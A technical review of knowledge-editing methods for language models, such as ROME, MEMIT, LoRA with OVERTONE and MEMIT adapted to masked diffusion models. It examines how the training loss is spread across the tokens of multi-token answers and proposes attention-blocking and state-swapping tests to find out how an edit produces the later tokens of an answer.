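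The experiments combined OVERTONE with four editing methods, FT-M, LoRA, MELO and WISE, on LLaMA 2 7B Chat and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, using five datasets including ZsRE. MELO and WISE store new knowledge in additional parameters and use a gate to decide when to apply them. ROME and MEMIT were included only as baselines, trained with their usual loss.

The table shows results for single ZsRE edits to LLaMA 2, in percent. Reliability is accuracy on the edited prompt, and generality is accuracy on rephrasings of it. Portability is accuracy on questions that require reasoning from the new fact, and locality is the share of answers to unrelated prompts that stay the same.

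| Method | Reliability | Generality | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 99.8 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 93.0 |
| FT-M with OVERTONE | 99.8 | 96.8 | 57.1 | 96.5 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| LoRA with OVERTONE | 100.0 | 94.3 | 61.2 | 87.2 |
| MELO | 100.0 | 96.8 | 27.1 | 92.4 |
| MELO with OVERTONE | 100.0 | 93.3 | 50.4 | 97.2 |
| WISE | 92.4 | 70.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| WISE with OVERTONE | 97.6 | 76.1 | 54.2 | 100.0 |
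| ROME | 96.6 | 83.9 | 55.7 | 97.0 |
| MEMIT | 94.2 | 88.2 | 57.9 | 98.3 |

LoRA gained the most from OVERTONE, and three of the four methods lost some generality. On MQuAKE, a dataset of reasoning questions, LoRA's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 39% to 48% for LLaMA 2 and from 35% to 40% for LLaMA 3. After 100 consecutive ZsRE edits to LLaMA 2, LoRA averaged 0.6% over the four measures with the ordinary loss and 59.1% with OVERTONE.

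The ablation suggests that the softer target does little on its own and that most of the gain depends on letting training stop separately for each token. When Liu and colleagues set ε to zero, leaving only the softer target, LoRA's portability on ZsRE was 26.6% and its locality 41.1%, not far above ordinary LoRA. They did not include a run that stops on the average loss, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from treating tokens separately and how much from training less.

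They also prove that, for some λ, OVERTONE's gradient is closer than the ordinary gradient to the direction of retraining with the fact replaced. The proof assumes that the model has fully converged and that the gradient from the filtered predictions is nearly parallel to the one that removes the old fact. The second assumption would be hard to verify for a real edit.

Rozner and colleagues use the imbalance in another way. Their method, KDPO, raises the probability of the new answer and lowers that of the model's current answer, generated under teacher forcing. In the Messi example, if the model already predicts "Italy" after "Milan", the two terms for that token cancel, so only the city is trained. In a test of consecutive ZsRE edits to LLaMA 3 8B, KDPO had 40.4% locality, compared with 4.5% for FT-M, with similar edit success. KDPO also compares the model with a copy from before the edit,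 so the higher locality can't be attributed to the cancellation alone.

### What carries over to an optimized vector

Liu and colleagues measured the losses before any editing, so their results should apply directly to ROME and MEMIT, although ROME's random prefixes would change the exact values slightly. The gradient formula also applies, with the delta in place of the weights.

The LoRA training curves may not carry over to a single delta. LoRA changes weights that the model uses at every position, so it can directly alter how the model processes "Donald" when predicting "Trump". A single delta of limited length has much less freedom, so the later tokens may overfit less, or the delta may overfit in some way that the LoRA curves don't show.

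ROME does overfit as measured by the underfitting degree, at least for single tokens. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT-2 XL gave the new target token a probability above 99% after CounterFact edits, but gave the correct token about 60% for facts it already knew. If 60% is typical of the old answers, the underfitting degree after an edit would be around −0.5. But we can't tell from one-token targets whether a vector overfits different tokens at different rates.

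ROME's scores in the table also show little sign of the damage seen with LoRA. On single ZsRE edits, ROME scored far higher than ordinary LoRA on both portability and locality. On a set of counterfactual Wikidata edits, however, ordinary LoRA had higher portability (71.9% against ROME's 56.9%), although its locality was only 10.0%.

OVERTONE needs only the model's predictions at the answer positions, so it could replace the target loss in ROME or MEMIT without other changes. Both methods already limit the size of the delta and can stop early, so OVERTONE would probably help them less than it helps LoRA.

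### Answers whose loss falls later

The loss is concentrated on the first token where the target differs from the model's prediction, and that token may not be y1. The next table gives illustrative probabilities for four kinds of target.

| Target | Probabilities | Losses | Share on y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New Delhi", replacing "New York" | 0.9, 0.001 | 0.11, 6.91 | 2% |
| The year 1987, one digit per token | 0.95, 0.95, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.05, 2.30, 2.30 | 1% |
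| An invented name in three pieces | 0.001, 0.01, 0.01 | 6.91, 4.61, 4.61 | 43% |
| A Tamil letter as three bytes | 0.99, 0.7, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.36, 3.91 | under 1% |

When the old and new answers share a first token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" do, the model already predicts that token, so nearly all the gradient comes from the next position. The same happens when the new answer begins with a common word such as "The". Wen and Zhang had to allow for this in their scoring, so when the model's top choice was a function word, they let it continue until it produced a different kind of word.

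Published measurements of such cases are indirect. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the errors that several editing methods made on ZsRE. The most common type was partial token replacement, which the study attributes to a conflict between the model's original knowledge and the target. So an edited model can still produce tokens from its old knowledge at some positions of the answer, as it might produce "Argentina" after "Milan". The study does not separate targets that share a first token with the old answer.

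A model can assign nearly all its probability to birth years starting with 19 but spread that probability widely over the last two digits. If all ten digits are equally likely at each of those two positions, the loss is 2.30 per digit. The tokenizer affects how this loss is divided among tokens. Llama 3 groups up to three digits and would split 1987 into "198" and "7", while Qwen models read one digit at a time.

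In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), two interventions on Qwen3-4B produced numbers with the same first digit but different second digits. The experiment changed individual activations during generation, without editing any weights. The unmodified model chose 17, while one intervention made it choose 24 and the other 27. With a second wording of the prompt, the interventions produced 23 and 27. These are only two prompts, and one of the interventions was more than twice as large as the normal output of the MLP it modified. Still, a year or a quantity is probably a harder target for an edit than a familiar name with the same number of tokens.

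**Invented and rare names.** An invented name appears nowhere in the training text, so the model can't have learned to complete it. Each token has a substantial loss, although ordinary spelling patterns reduce it a little. A realistic example is the name of a company founded after the model was trained. A rare name falls between an invented name and a familiar one, depending on how often it appeared in training.

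Where the loss falls depends on how much each token narrows down the answer, not directly on the number of tokens. By the chain rule, the token losses add up to the negative log-probability of the whole name. "Mahatma Gandhi" could have ten tokens and still have nearly all its loss on the first, provided that token already identified Gandhi. But shorter tokens fit more names, so if the first token were only "M", it would rule out far fewer answers and more of the loss would fall on later tokens.

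An answer's token count depends on its language and script. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its tokenizer uses 2.3 tokens per Tamil word in Tamil script and 6.0 for the same text in Latin letters. For Bengali, the figures are 2.1 and 3.4. A two-word name in romanized Tamil would therefore take about 12 tokens. The tokenizer was built for Indian languages, so a general-purpose one may well need more.

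In an extreme case, the tokenizer has no token for a character and splits the character into bytes. In UTF-8, every Tamil letter takes three bytes. The first is always the same, and the second has only two possible values. A model that expects Tamil text will predict the first byte almost perfectly whatever the answer is, so most of the loss on the first letter falls on its third byte. The Indic paper measured tokenization but did not test edits, so how the loss divides in these languages has yet to be measured.

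When the answer is a sentence or paragraph, the loss tends to rise again wherever new information appears. In *DynEdit*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) computed the entropy of the unedited model's prediction at each target token, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy was mostly low for function words and much higher for names, nouns and other content words. The high-entropy tokens were also harder to edit correctly, so Fu and colleagues give them more weight in the loss. They argue that the gradients of many unimportant tokens can otherwise outweigh those of a few important ones. By the gradient formula, the unimportant tokens should have this effect mainly when the model still predicts them poorly.

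However, a model that gives "Joe" a probability of 0.95 has low entropy at that position but a high loss on "Donald". Weighting by entropy could therefore give too little weight to the first token of a short edit that contradicts a confident prediction. The per-token loss measures this conflict directly and can be computed from the same forward pass.

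## Two ways a later answer token can be produced, and tests that separate them

A low starting loss on "Trump" means the unedited model can finish the name once it has "Donald". It doesn't show how the edited model gets to "Trump", because the value vector is still present at "States" when the model predicts that word and may contribute to the prediction.

### Three routes to the second token

In "The president of United States is Donald", the model predicts "Trump" at the position of "Donald". It can get there in three ways:

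- By the direct route, "Donald" attends to "States" and reads the edited state.
- By the relay route, "Donald" attends to "is", which has already taken in part of the vector from "States".
- By name completion, the model predicts "Trump" because "Donald" is in the input, using knowledge it had before the edit.

The direct and relay routes both use the vector to predict "Trump". Name completion needs it only to produce "Donald".

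*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes attention heads that copy whole multi-token words by attending to the ends of words. These heads are a possible mechanism for the direct route, since the last subject token is at the end of a name and they could plausibly read a value vector there. The evidence for them comes from copying tasks, not from edited models.

The relay route needs two successive attention steps above the edited layer. ROME edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18 of 48, which leaves plenty of layers for both steps. But if the answer reaches the "is" position only in the upper layers, few layers remain for attention to carry it to the "Donald" position.

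Name completion can use the unedited part of the prompt as well as the first token. "Donald" alone might continue with "Duck", but the words "The president of" make "Trump" more likely. So name completion here means any continuation the model could produce without the edit, given the correct first token.

The two ways can also combine. Suppose an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in New Delhi. The vector might represent India in general, without encoding the token "Delhi", and the model might then produce "Delhi" because its original training linked India and "New" to that token. This counts as using the vector, since the second token would be different without it, but it also depends on the link learned before the edit.

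### The vector's contribution to a token

The vector's contribution to answer token i is

cᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, y1, …, yᵢ₋₁, with the edit) − log P(yᵢ | x, y1, …, yᵢ₋₁, without it)

Both terms use teacher forcing, so the unedited model is also given the correct earlier tokens. Each token's contribution is the drop in its loss. By the chain rule, the contributions sum to the logarithm of the factor by which the edit multiplies the probability of the whole answer.

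The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Target | Token | Without the edit | With the edit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Donald | 0.001 | 0.95 | 6.86 |
| | Trump | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| New Delhi | New | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.55 |
| | Delhi | 0.001 | 0.90 | 6.80 |

The two edited models predict the second token about equally well, but the vector supplies about 1% of the total contribution for "Trump" and 60% for "Delhi". A contribution can also be negative if the vector makes a later token less likely.

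A small contribution means that the model did not need the vector to predict that token, but the vector may still encode it. A token that starts at a probability of 0.90 can gain at most 0.11 in log probability, however much the vector encodes. Comparing margins, log(p/(1−p)), partly solves this problem because they have no upper limit. On that scale "Trump" gains 1.28 and "Delhi" gains 9.10. Finding out whether the vector could produce "Trump" without help from name completion takes a different kind of test.

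It also matters how the edit enters the model. Changing the weights can affect positions other than the last subject token, because every position in that layer uses the same matrix. From ROME's formula, the change in the MLP output at a position with key k is

(Ŵ − W)k = s(k) (v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

The factor s(k) is 1 for the subject's own key and should be close to zero for unrelated ones. If it were 0.1 at "Donald", the model would add a tenth of the change at that token, without any attention to "States". Inserting the vector at the last subject token during the forward pass, as the optimizer does, prevents this direct addition. Repeating the measurement with the edited weights then shows how much the edit contributes in practice.

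### What each route predicts

No published study appears to have blocked attention from the later answer tokens of a ROME or MEMIT edit, or to have trained the vector on the first token alone and then checked the remaining tokens, so most of the tests in this table are proposals. Each entry gives the expected result for the second token, y2, if the model used only that route.

| Test | Direct route | Relay route | Name completion |
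|---|---|---|---|
| Block answer positions from attending to the last subject token | Less likely | Little change | Little change |
| Block them from the rest of the prompt as well | Less likely | Less likely | Little change |
| Train the vector on y1 only | Less likely than after training on both tokens | Same as direct | As likely as after training on both |
| Use an invented name | Correct | Same as direct | Wrong |
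| Compare two targets with the same y1 | Differs between the two edits | Same as direct | The same after both edits |
| Force a different y1 | More likely than in the unedited model | Same as direct | No change |

A real edit will probably show a mixture, so the sizes of the effects matter more than whether a result matches a column exactly.

### How attention blocking works

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention blocking, which they call attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used it to study how an unedited model gets a fact from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking it between two positions in a layer stops information from passing directly between them in that layer.

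An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions and adds a mask M before applying the softmax:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √(d/H) + M)

Q and K hold the queries and keys for all positions, d is the size of the hidden state, and H is the number of heads. (These keys are separate from the MLP key vector that identifies a subject.) The mask is normally 0 for earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones, which prevents tokens from attending to later tokens. To stop position r from attending to position c, Geva and colleagues set M at row r and column c to minus infinity in every head of the layer, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero.

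Blocking attention to one token also makes the position read more from the remaining tokens, because the weights still have to add up to one. For example, if the attention weights at "Donald" were 0.5 on "States", 0.3 on "The" and 0.2 on itself, blocking "States" would change them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly. They blocked attention from the last prompt position over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other prompt tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The last position thus seems to receive the relation first and then use it to extract the right attribute from the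 subject.

Causal tracing shows where the model holds information, while blocking tests the path that the information takes.

If the block covers only some layers, information can still pass between the two positions in an earlier layer or travel through a third position. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and used windows of several layers to reduce it. They scored only the first token of each answer, even when it was a piece of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Studying a second token requires starting the block from the position of the first answer token.

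### Blocking the routes in an edited model

For "Donald Trump", the first block would stop "Donald" from attending to "States" in every layer above the edit. This closes the direct route but leaves the relay through "is". Stopping "Donald" from attending to "is" too would close the relay. In a longer answer, every answer position needs the same blocks, because otherwise the third token could be predicted from a copy of the vector's information held at the second token.

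Blocking only the last subject token is enough for this test. Geva and colleagues counted how often the attention output in at least one layer pointed to the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened for 68.2% of prompts normally, 37.7% with the last subject token blocked, and 30.2% with the whole subject blocked. So the earlier subject tokens also contribute in an unedited model. But a vector inserted at "States" never reaches "United", so blocking "United" would remove only the model's original knowledge.

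Even the narrower block removes some of that knowledge along with the edit. In the Messi example, blocking attention to his name would remove the model's association between Messi and Argentina. "Italy" might then become more likely after "Milan", even if the vector had been raising its probability. This is a realistic concern because *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found attention heads in later layers of ROME- and MEMIT-edited models that bring the original knowledge to the last position.

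The minimum control is to apply the same block to the unedited model, with the correct first token in its input. If "Trump" falls by the same amount in both models, the drop is unrelated to the edit. When the edit is an inserted vector and both routes are closed in every layer above it, the two models must give identical predictions, so comparing them helps check that the code works.

Swapping states is cleaner than blocking them because it removes only the edit's effect and leaves the original knowledge available. The test first runs the unedited model on the same text and saves its hidden states. Then, in the run with the vector, the first answer token reads the saved state instead of the edited one at the positions of interest. The example below shows how this might look for the Space Needle edit, with illustrative probabilities. The input is "The Space Needle is located in New", and its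 last subject token is "le".

| What the position of "New" reads | P("Delhi") | Remaining contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Edited states throughout | 0.90 | 6.80 |
| Unedited state at "le" | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| Unedited states at "is located in" | 0.60 | 6.40 |
| Unedited states at all four | 0.001 | 0 |

Closing the direct route causes a loss of 3.8 and closing the relay causes a loss of 0.4. The sum, 4.2, is much less than 6.8. Each route can partly compensate for the other, so no single swap measures a route's full contribution. The fairest report would include all four rows.

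*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that when researchers remove a layer, later layers often contribute more and restore part of the output. A small drop after blocking a route is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using it.

Holmov and colleagues also argue that ROME and MEMIT edits succeed by writing an unusually strong signal at the edited layer, which later layers attend to so heavily that it suppresses the original fact. If so, the direct route should be strong for the first token. It might also be strong for the second, but their edits came from CounterFact, where almost every target is a single token.

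Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran what is probably the closest published attention experiment on an edited model, in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. They saved the attention weights of unedited GPT-J and substituted them into a ROME-edited copy, ten layers at a time, which lowered the probability of the edited answer by 54% on one task and 90% on another. This changes how much each position attends to the subject but not what it reads there. They also used prompts for which the edited answer is wrong, such as a question about the Eiffel Tower's colour after an edit to its location. Applying the same intervention at "Donald" and measuring the probability of "Trump" would be a fairly small change to the experiment.

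The right layers to block depend on the model. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which reused Geva and colleagues' method on prompts in English and other languages, found the effect in layers 10 to 20. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers matter more than MLPs for recall at the last subject token in Qwen-based models. Layer ranges taken from GPT-J may miss part of the effect in those models.

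### Training the vector on the first token only

An experimenter can easily run this test with the existing code by giving ROME the target "Donald" instead of "Donald Trump", computing the vector as usual, and letting the model continue. The experimenter then compares this vector's contribution to "Trump" with that of a vector trained on both tokens.

If the two contributions are equal, including "Trump" in the loss made no difference, but the vector may still have helped produce it. The easiest way to make "Donald" likely after "The president of United States is" may be to move the hidden state toward Donald Trump as a person, which would make "Trump" more likely too, even if the vector was trained only on "Donald".

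*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) draws a similar distinction for ordinary models. In pre-caching, a model computes features at one position that are useless for the next token but help with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones. The paper's experiments with GPT-2 favour the breadcrumbs hypothesis, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Gemma 2. If edits work the same way, a vector trained on "Donald" would often help produce "Trump" as a side effect.

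So the comparison needs the unedited model as a third condition:

| Contribution to y2 from the y1-only vector | Contribution from the full vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | About 0 | Name completion |
| Clearly positive | About the same | Features that serve both tokens |
| About 0 | Clearly positive | Information added by the loss on y2 |

The first row is convincing only if the probability of y2 had room to rise. "Trump" at 0.90 has very little, so a name that the model completes about half the time would be a better choice.

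The two vectors should also give the first token about the same probability, which ROME's stopping rule does not guarantee. Different random openings also lead to different vectors, so a difference between two single runs could be noise.

The reverse experiment may also be worth running, with "Donald" in the input but a label only on "Trump", so that the optimizer has to fit the second token alone. Success would show that a vector at "States" can influence the prediction of "Trump", but not that it does so in ordinary edits.

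### Invented names and shared first tokens

Using an invented name as the answer almost entirely rules out name completion. Suppose the unedited model gives the three pieces of such a name probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.01, each after the correct earlier pieces. If the edited model gives all three 0.95, their log probabilities rise by 6.86, 4.55 and 4.55 nats, and the last two increases can't come from prior knowledge of the name. If only the first piece becomes likely, the vector did not supply the rest.

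Such a failure could occur because the vector cannot hold three tokens, 20 steps are too few, or the limit on the delta's length is too tight. Running the optimizer for longer with a looser limit would help to tell these causes apart. Ordinary spelling patterns can also make later pieces guessable, so the test should use contributions instead of raw accuracy.

Pairs of targets that share a first token allow a tighter comparison. We can train one vector to move the Space Needle to "New York" and another to move it to "New Delhi", then insert each in turn and give the model the same input, ending in "New". The text and the weights are identical in both runs, so a model that was only completing the name would predict the same next token each time. If "Delhi" has a probability of 0.90 with one vector and 0.001 with the other, the whole difference must come from the vectors.

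This test works well for showing that the vector matters, but it doesn't show what the vector encodes. A vector that represents India would pass as easily as one that represents "Delhi". Checking the probabilities of other words at the same position might help distinguish the two. If "Mumbai" and "Indian" also become more likely after "New", even slightly, the vector probably encodes the topic and the rest of the model determines the word.

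Both designs are limited because they use targets whose second token has a high loss at the start, so the optimizer has to put information about that token into the vector. This is much less necessary for "Donald Trump", whose second token is easy to predict from the first. A positive result would therefore show what a vector can carry, but it would be weaker evidence about a typical edit. Testing familiar names of the same length alongside the invented ones would show how much the results differ.

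### Forcing a different first token

The last test in the table gives the edited model a first answer token that differs from the edit's target. After an edit to "Donald Trump", the input becomes "The president of United States is Joe". Under name completion, the model should predict "Biden" exactly as it did before the edit. If the vector carries "Trump" to this position, "Trump" should become more likely than in the unedited model, even though it doesn't fit the text and may stay well below "Biden". For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.05 would be a contribution of 3.9.

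*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* includes the closest published version of this test, on models edited with ROME, MEMIT and two related methods. It gives the original and edited models the same first token and measures how often their later tokens agree. Agreement would suggest that the edit no longer affects later tokens once the first is fixed. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the edit may be making the rest of the new answer more likely or just disrupting the text in general. Measuring the probability of y2 would distinguish these two effects.

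A null result with "Joe" would be weak evidence that the vector doesn't promote "Trump", because "Biden" is such a strong continuation that it could hide the effect. A neutral word such as "Mr" leaves the surname open, but the model may then continue with "Donald Trump", because the vector was trained to produce "Donald" first. Recording the probabilities of both target tokens would show whether this happens. The vector may also affect "Trump" only when "Donald" is in the input, because what the model attends to depends on the current token. In that case, the test would miss a contribution that matters in normal use.

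A related method removes the original prompt. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a hidden state from GPT-J at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and put it into an unrelated prompt, such as a request for information about something. They then supplied "New" and checked whether the model predicted "York". Because the model might predict "York" from "New" alone, they compared the results with a bigram baseline, which predicts each token from the one before it using counts from 900,000 documents. The baseline was right 20.1% of the time.

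The same procedure should work for a value vector if the new prompt is chosen carefully. Pal and colleagues moved states from the position that predicts the next token, but a value vector belongs at the end of a subject's name, so the new prompt should have a name at that point and ask for the same relation. The model's own prediction on the new prompt, with the same first token and no inserted vector, would be a better baseline than bigram counts. If "Trump" is much more likely with the vector than without it, the vector contains information about the second token, whether or not the model needs that information in the original prompt.

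## What experiments show about the source of later tokens

Published experiments cover parts of these tests. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* includes the forced-first-token comparison, and Park and Jo fit a MEMIT vector while masks hide the whole answer. Other work measures how much a single hidden state in an unedited model reveals about tokens further ahead.

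### Supplying the original model's first token

The method in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* removes selected edits by changing the weights until the model's next-token probabilities are close to their values before editing. It fits only the first token of the old answer and assumes that the remaining tokens will follow. The researchers checked this assumption on edited models before reversing the edits.

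The original model continued each CounterFact prompt, and the edited model was then forced to begin with the same token and continue from there. The table gives two percentages: "first" is how often the two models chose the same first token without forcing, and "next" is how often they agreed on the tokens after it, up to ten per prompt. SimIE adjusts a series of ROME edits so that the result resembles editing all the facts at once.

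| Editing method | GPT-2 XL, first | GPT-2 XL, next | Mistral 7B, first | Mistral 7B, next | Llama 3 8B, first | Llama 3 8B, next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0 | 39.2 | 5 | 54.7 | 0 | 54.1 |
| SimIE | 0 | 36.7 | 5 | 56.8 | 1 | 53.9 |
| MEMIT | 7 | 57.3 | 5 | 52.4 | 0 | 49.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 47.2 | 5 | 56.9 | 0 | 55.5 |

The edits worked, since the edited models almost never began as the original did. Once they had the original first token, they matched 37% to 57% of what followed. Differences between editing methods are hard to interpret because most of the "next" figures have a standard deviation of 14 to 18 points. If these come from two runs, as in the study's main experiments, the runs typically differed by 20 to 25 points.

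A match on about half the tokens could still be consistent with name completion, because this measure is strict. The edited model apparently generated the later tokens freely, so one different word could change or shift everything after it. If the two models had a 90% chance of choosing the same token at each step, and never matched again after their first difference, their average agreement over ten tokens would be only 59%.

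A bigger problem is that nearly all CounterFact answers are one token long, so most of the compared text comes after the answer. For example, the original Llama 3 continues a prompt about the language of "Du gamla, du fria" with "Swedish. It is a North Germanic language spoken". Agreement on "It is a North Germanic language" shows that the edited model still writes similar sentences about Swedish, but not whether it can finish a multi-token name.

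The experiment also tests whether the model returns to the old answer, not whether it completes the new one. In the presidential example, it would supply "Joe" and check for "Biden", so it would not measure the probability of "Trump" after "Donald". A vector could contribute heavily to "Trump" and still have little effect on "Biden". The old answer is also probably easier to complete, because the model's original knowledge of the subject supports it.

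The result is reasonable evidence that an edit's influence often fades once the text has begun to give the old answer, but weak evidence about how the model finishes the new one. Running the same comparison on unedited facts would show how much of the disagreement comes from general disruption of the model.

### Fitting one vector while masks hide the answer

A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a row of mask tokens. It predicts every masked token at once, fills in one or more, usually those it is most confident about, and repeats until no masks are left. Each position can attend to all the others, including later ones.

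Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to these models. To change Messi's team to "Inter Miami", they put two masks after the prompt and optimized the delta until the model predicted "Inter" at the first mask and "Miami" at the second. Neither token was visible to the model during optimization.

This rules out the usual form of name completion, but the two mask positions can attend to each other. The hidden state at the first mask may represent "Inter" by the middle layers, and the model could then use that state to predict "Miami" at the second mask in the same forward pass. Correct predictions at both masks therefore don't prove that the vector encodes "Miami" separately.

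They edited 200 KAMEL facts at each answer length from one to four tokens, replacing each answer with another object of the same relation. They compared each diffusion model with a left-to-right model of similar size on the same facts. LLaDA was paired with Llama 3, and Dream was paired with Qwen2.5, whose weights it started from. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded when the model generated the answer. The "corrected" columns are for a modified procedure, described below.

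| Tokens in the answer | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 | 92 | – | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 99 | 60 | 87 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 97 | 33 | 76 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 95 | 27 | 73 | 34 | 80 |

LLaDA's success rate fell from 92% to 27% as the answer grew from one token to four, while Llama 3's fell only from 98% to 89%. Many of LLaDA's failed answers were partly right. Of the failures on two-token answers, 74.1% had one correct token in its correct position. At least one token was correct in 63.0% of the failures on three-token answers and 59.9% of those on four-token answers.

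In these partial failures, the correct token may be the last one rather than the first, because LLaDA can fill the positions in any order. The counts also don't show whether the vector lacked the missing token or the model lost it during generation.

### Revealing one correct token

Park and Jo selected the LLaDA edits for which the model's top prediction was correct at every answer position while the whole answer was still masked. These cases are the best evidence here that one vector can support several answer tokens in the right order, even if the model itself contributes to the predictions. They then replaced the first mask with the correct token and ran the model again.

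At least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33.1% of the two-token cases, 35.1% of the three-token cases and 53.4% of the four-token cases. When two correct tokens were revealed, the rates were 19.5% for three-token answers and 19.0% for four-token answers.

Four-token answers failed more often mostly because they had more tokens that could fail. If each remaining token fails independently, the failure rates after one revealed token correspond to about 33% per token for two-token answers, 19% for three and 22% for four. On that assumption, a token in a three- or four-token answer was no more likely to fail than one in a two-token answer.

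If name completion is reliable, seeing "Inter" should make "Miami" easier to predict. Yet in a third of the two-token cases, the model failed to predict a second token that it had predicted correctly without seeing the first. In those cases, the correct first token and the model's prior knowledge were not enough to produce the second. This may be because the second position attends more to the newly visible token and less to the subject, and so receives less information from the vector.

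With the correction, the optimizer also fits partly revealed answers. The first step still masks the whole answer. Each later step reveals a random number of tokens, from none to all but one, at random positions, and fits the delta to the tokens that remain masked. The edited layers and the weight-update rule stay the same.

With this change, LLaDA's success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73%. The delta vector was no larger than before, so limited capacity was not the main reason for the original failures. The change also helped other editing methods. On the same four-token test, success rose from 34% to 91% with AlphaEdit and from 57% to 67% with PMET. PMET may have improved less because it optimizes both an attention component and an MLP component but writes only the MLP component into the weights.

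The correction doesn't isolate the vector's contribution, because showing the model part of the answer during optimization lets it use name completion again. The vector could now supply only the tokens the model can't infer and leave the rest to prior knowledge. The original edits are therefore the better test of how much a vector can supply, because they were fitted with no answer tokens visible.

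### Why left-to-right models lose less

In a left-to-right model, teacher forcing puts "Inter" in the input when the optimizer fits "Miami". If the edited model then generates "Inter", its next input matches the one used in optimization. LLaDA's uncorrected edits lacked this match because their optimization never included a partly filled answer.

The order in which LLaDA fills the masks does not seem to be the cause. When Park and Jo made it fill them from left to right, the uncorrected edits succeeded on 54% of two-token answers and 25% of four-token answers, slightly below the usual results. With the same order and the correction, the rates were 86% and 75%. The inputs used during optimization therefore matter much more than the order of generation.

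Llama 3's success rate fell by about 3% of its previous value with each additional token. This is close to what would happen if the model had a constant chance of about 97% of getting each later token right after getting the earlier ones right. The comparison is rough, because the facts differed at each length and some first tokens may have been harder than others.

The 97% figure could result from a vector that encodes the whole answer or from the unedited model's ability to complete most of the names. Many of KAMEL's answers are probably familiar names. Measuring the unedited model's probability for each later token on these same facts would take little compute and help distinguish the two explanations.

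### Reading later tokens from a hidden state

Experiments on unedited models can show whether a single hidden state ordinarily contains information about more than one future token. In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues moved hidden states from GPT-J into unrelated prompts. They tried four ordinary prompts and also trained a ten-token prompt for each layer to bring out the information in the state.

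The trained prompt worked best at layer 14 of 28, where it predicted the token after the next one with more than 48% accuracy, over twice that of the bigram baseline. At the same layer, the ordinary prompts were right about a fifth of the time, roughly the same as the baseline. So the state contains information about the later token, but a prompt may need training to extract it. This does not show that GPT-J uses the information when it writes the original text.

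They also trained linear models to predict the later token from the hidden state alone, without the first token. At the same layer, these models were right about a quarter of the time. This is not clear evidence that the state encodes the second token separately, because a linear model can learn that "York" often follows "New" and predict it from a state that encodes only "New".

The trained prompt was no more accurate on tokens in multi-token named entities than on other text. Its accuracy on the named-entity tokens was 44%, 42% and 37% for one, two and three tokens beyond the next. This is slight evidence against the idea that information about later tokens exists mainly for names.

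The most informative layer also depends on how far ahead the token is. Accuracy was highest in the last layer for the next token, but peaked in the middle layers for later tokens. MEMIT's last edited layer in GPT-J is layer 8, somewhat below that peak, so the model still has many layers left to turn the vector into specific words.

### Planned or incidental information

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* tests pre-caching against the breadcrumbs hypothesis with myopic training, which stops the loss at one position from changing how the model computes hidden states at earlier positions. A myopic model can still attend to those states, but it isn't trained to make them useful for later predictions.

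The researchers first built an artificial task in which it helps to compute a value early and store it for later. In one version, the stored values were needed at 30% of positions. The ordinary model's error was 0.003, while the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to compute information for later positions when doing so helps with the task.

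Preparing information for later tokens helped much less on ordinary text. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. However, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

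An edit is much closer to the artificial task, because the optimizer has no target for the token right after "States" and all of the target loss reaches the delta from later positions. In this sense, the optimized vector contains only information prepared for later use.

So the small effect in GPT-2's ordinary training doesn't mean the effect will be small in edits. But the later tokens of a familiar name already have low loss, which leaves the optimizer little to reduce.

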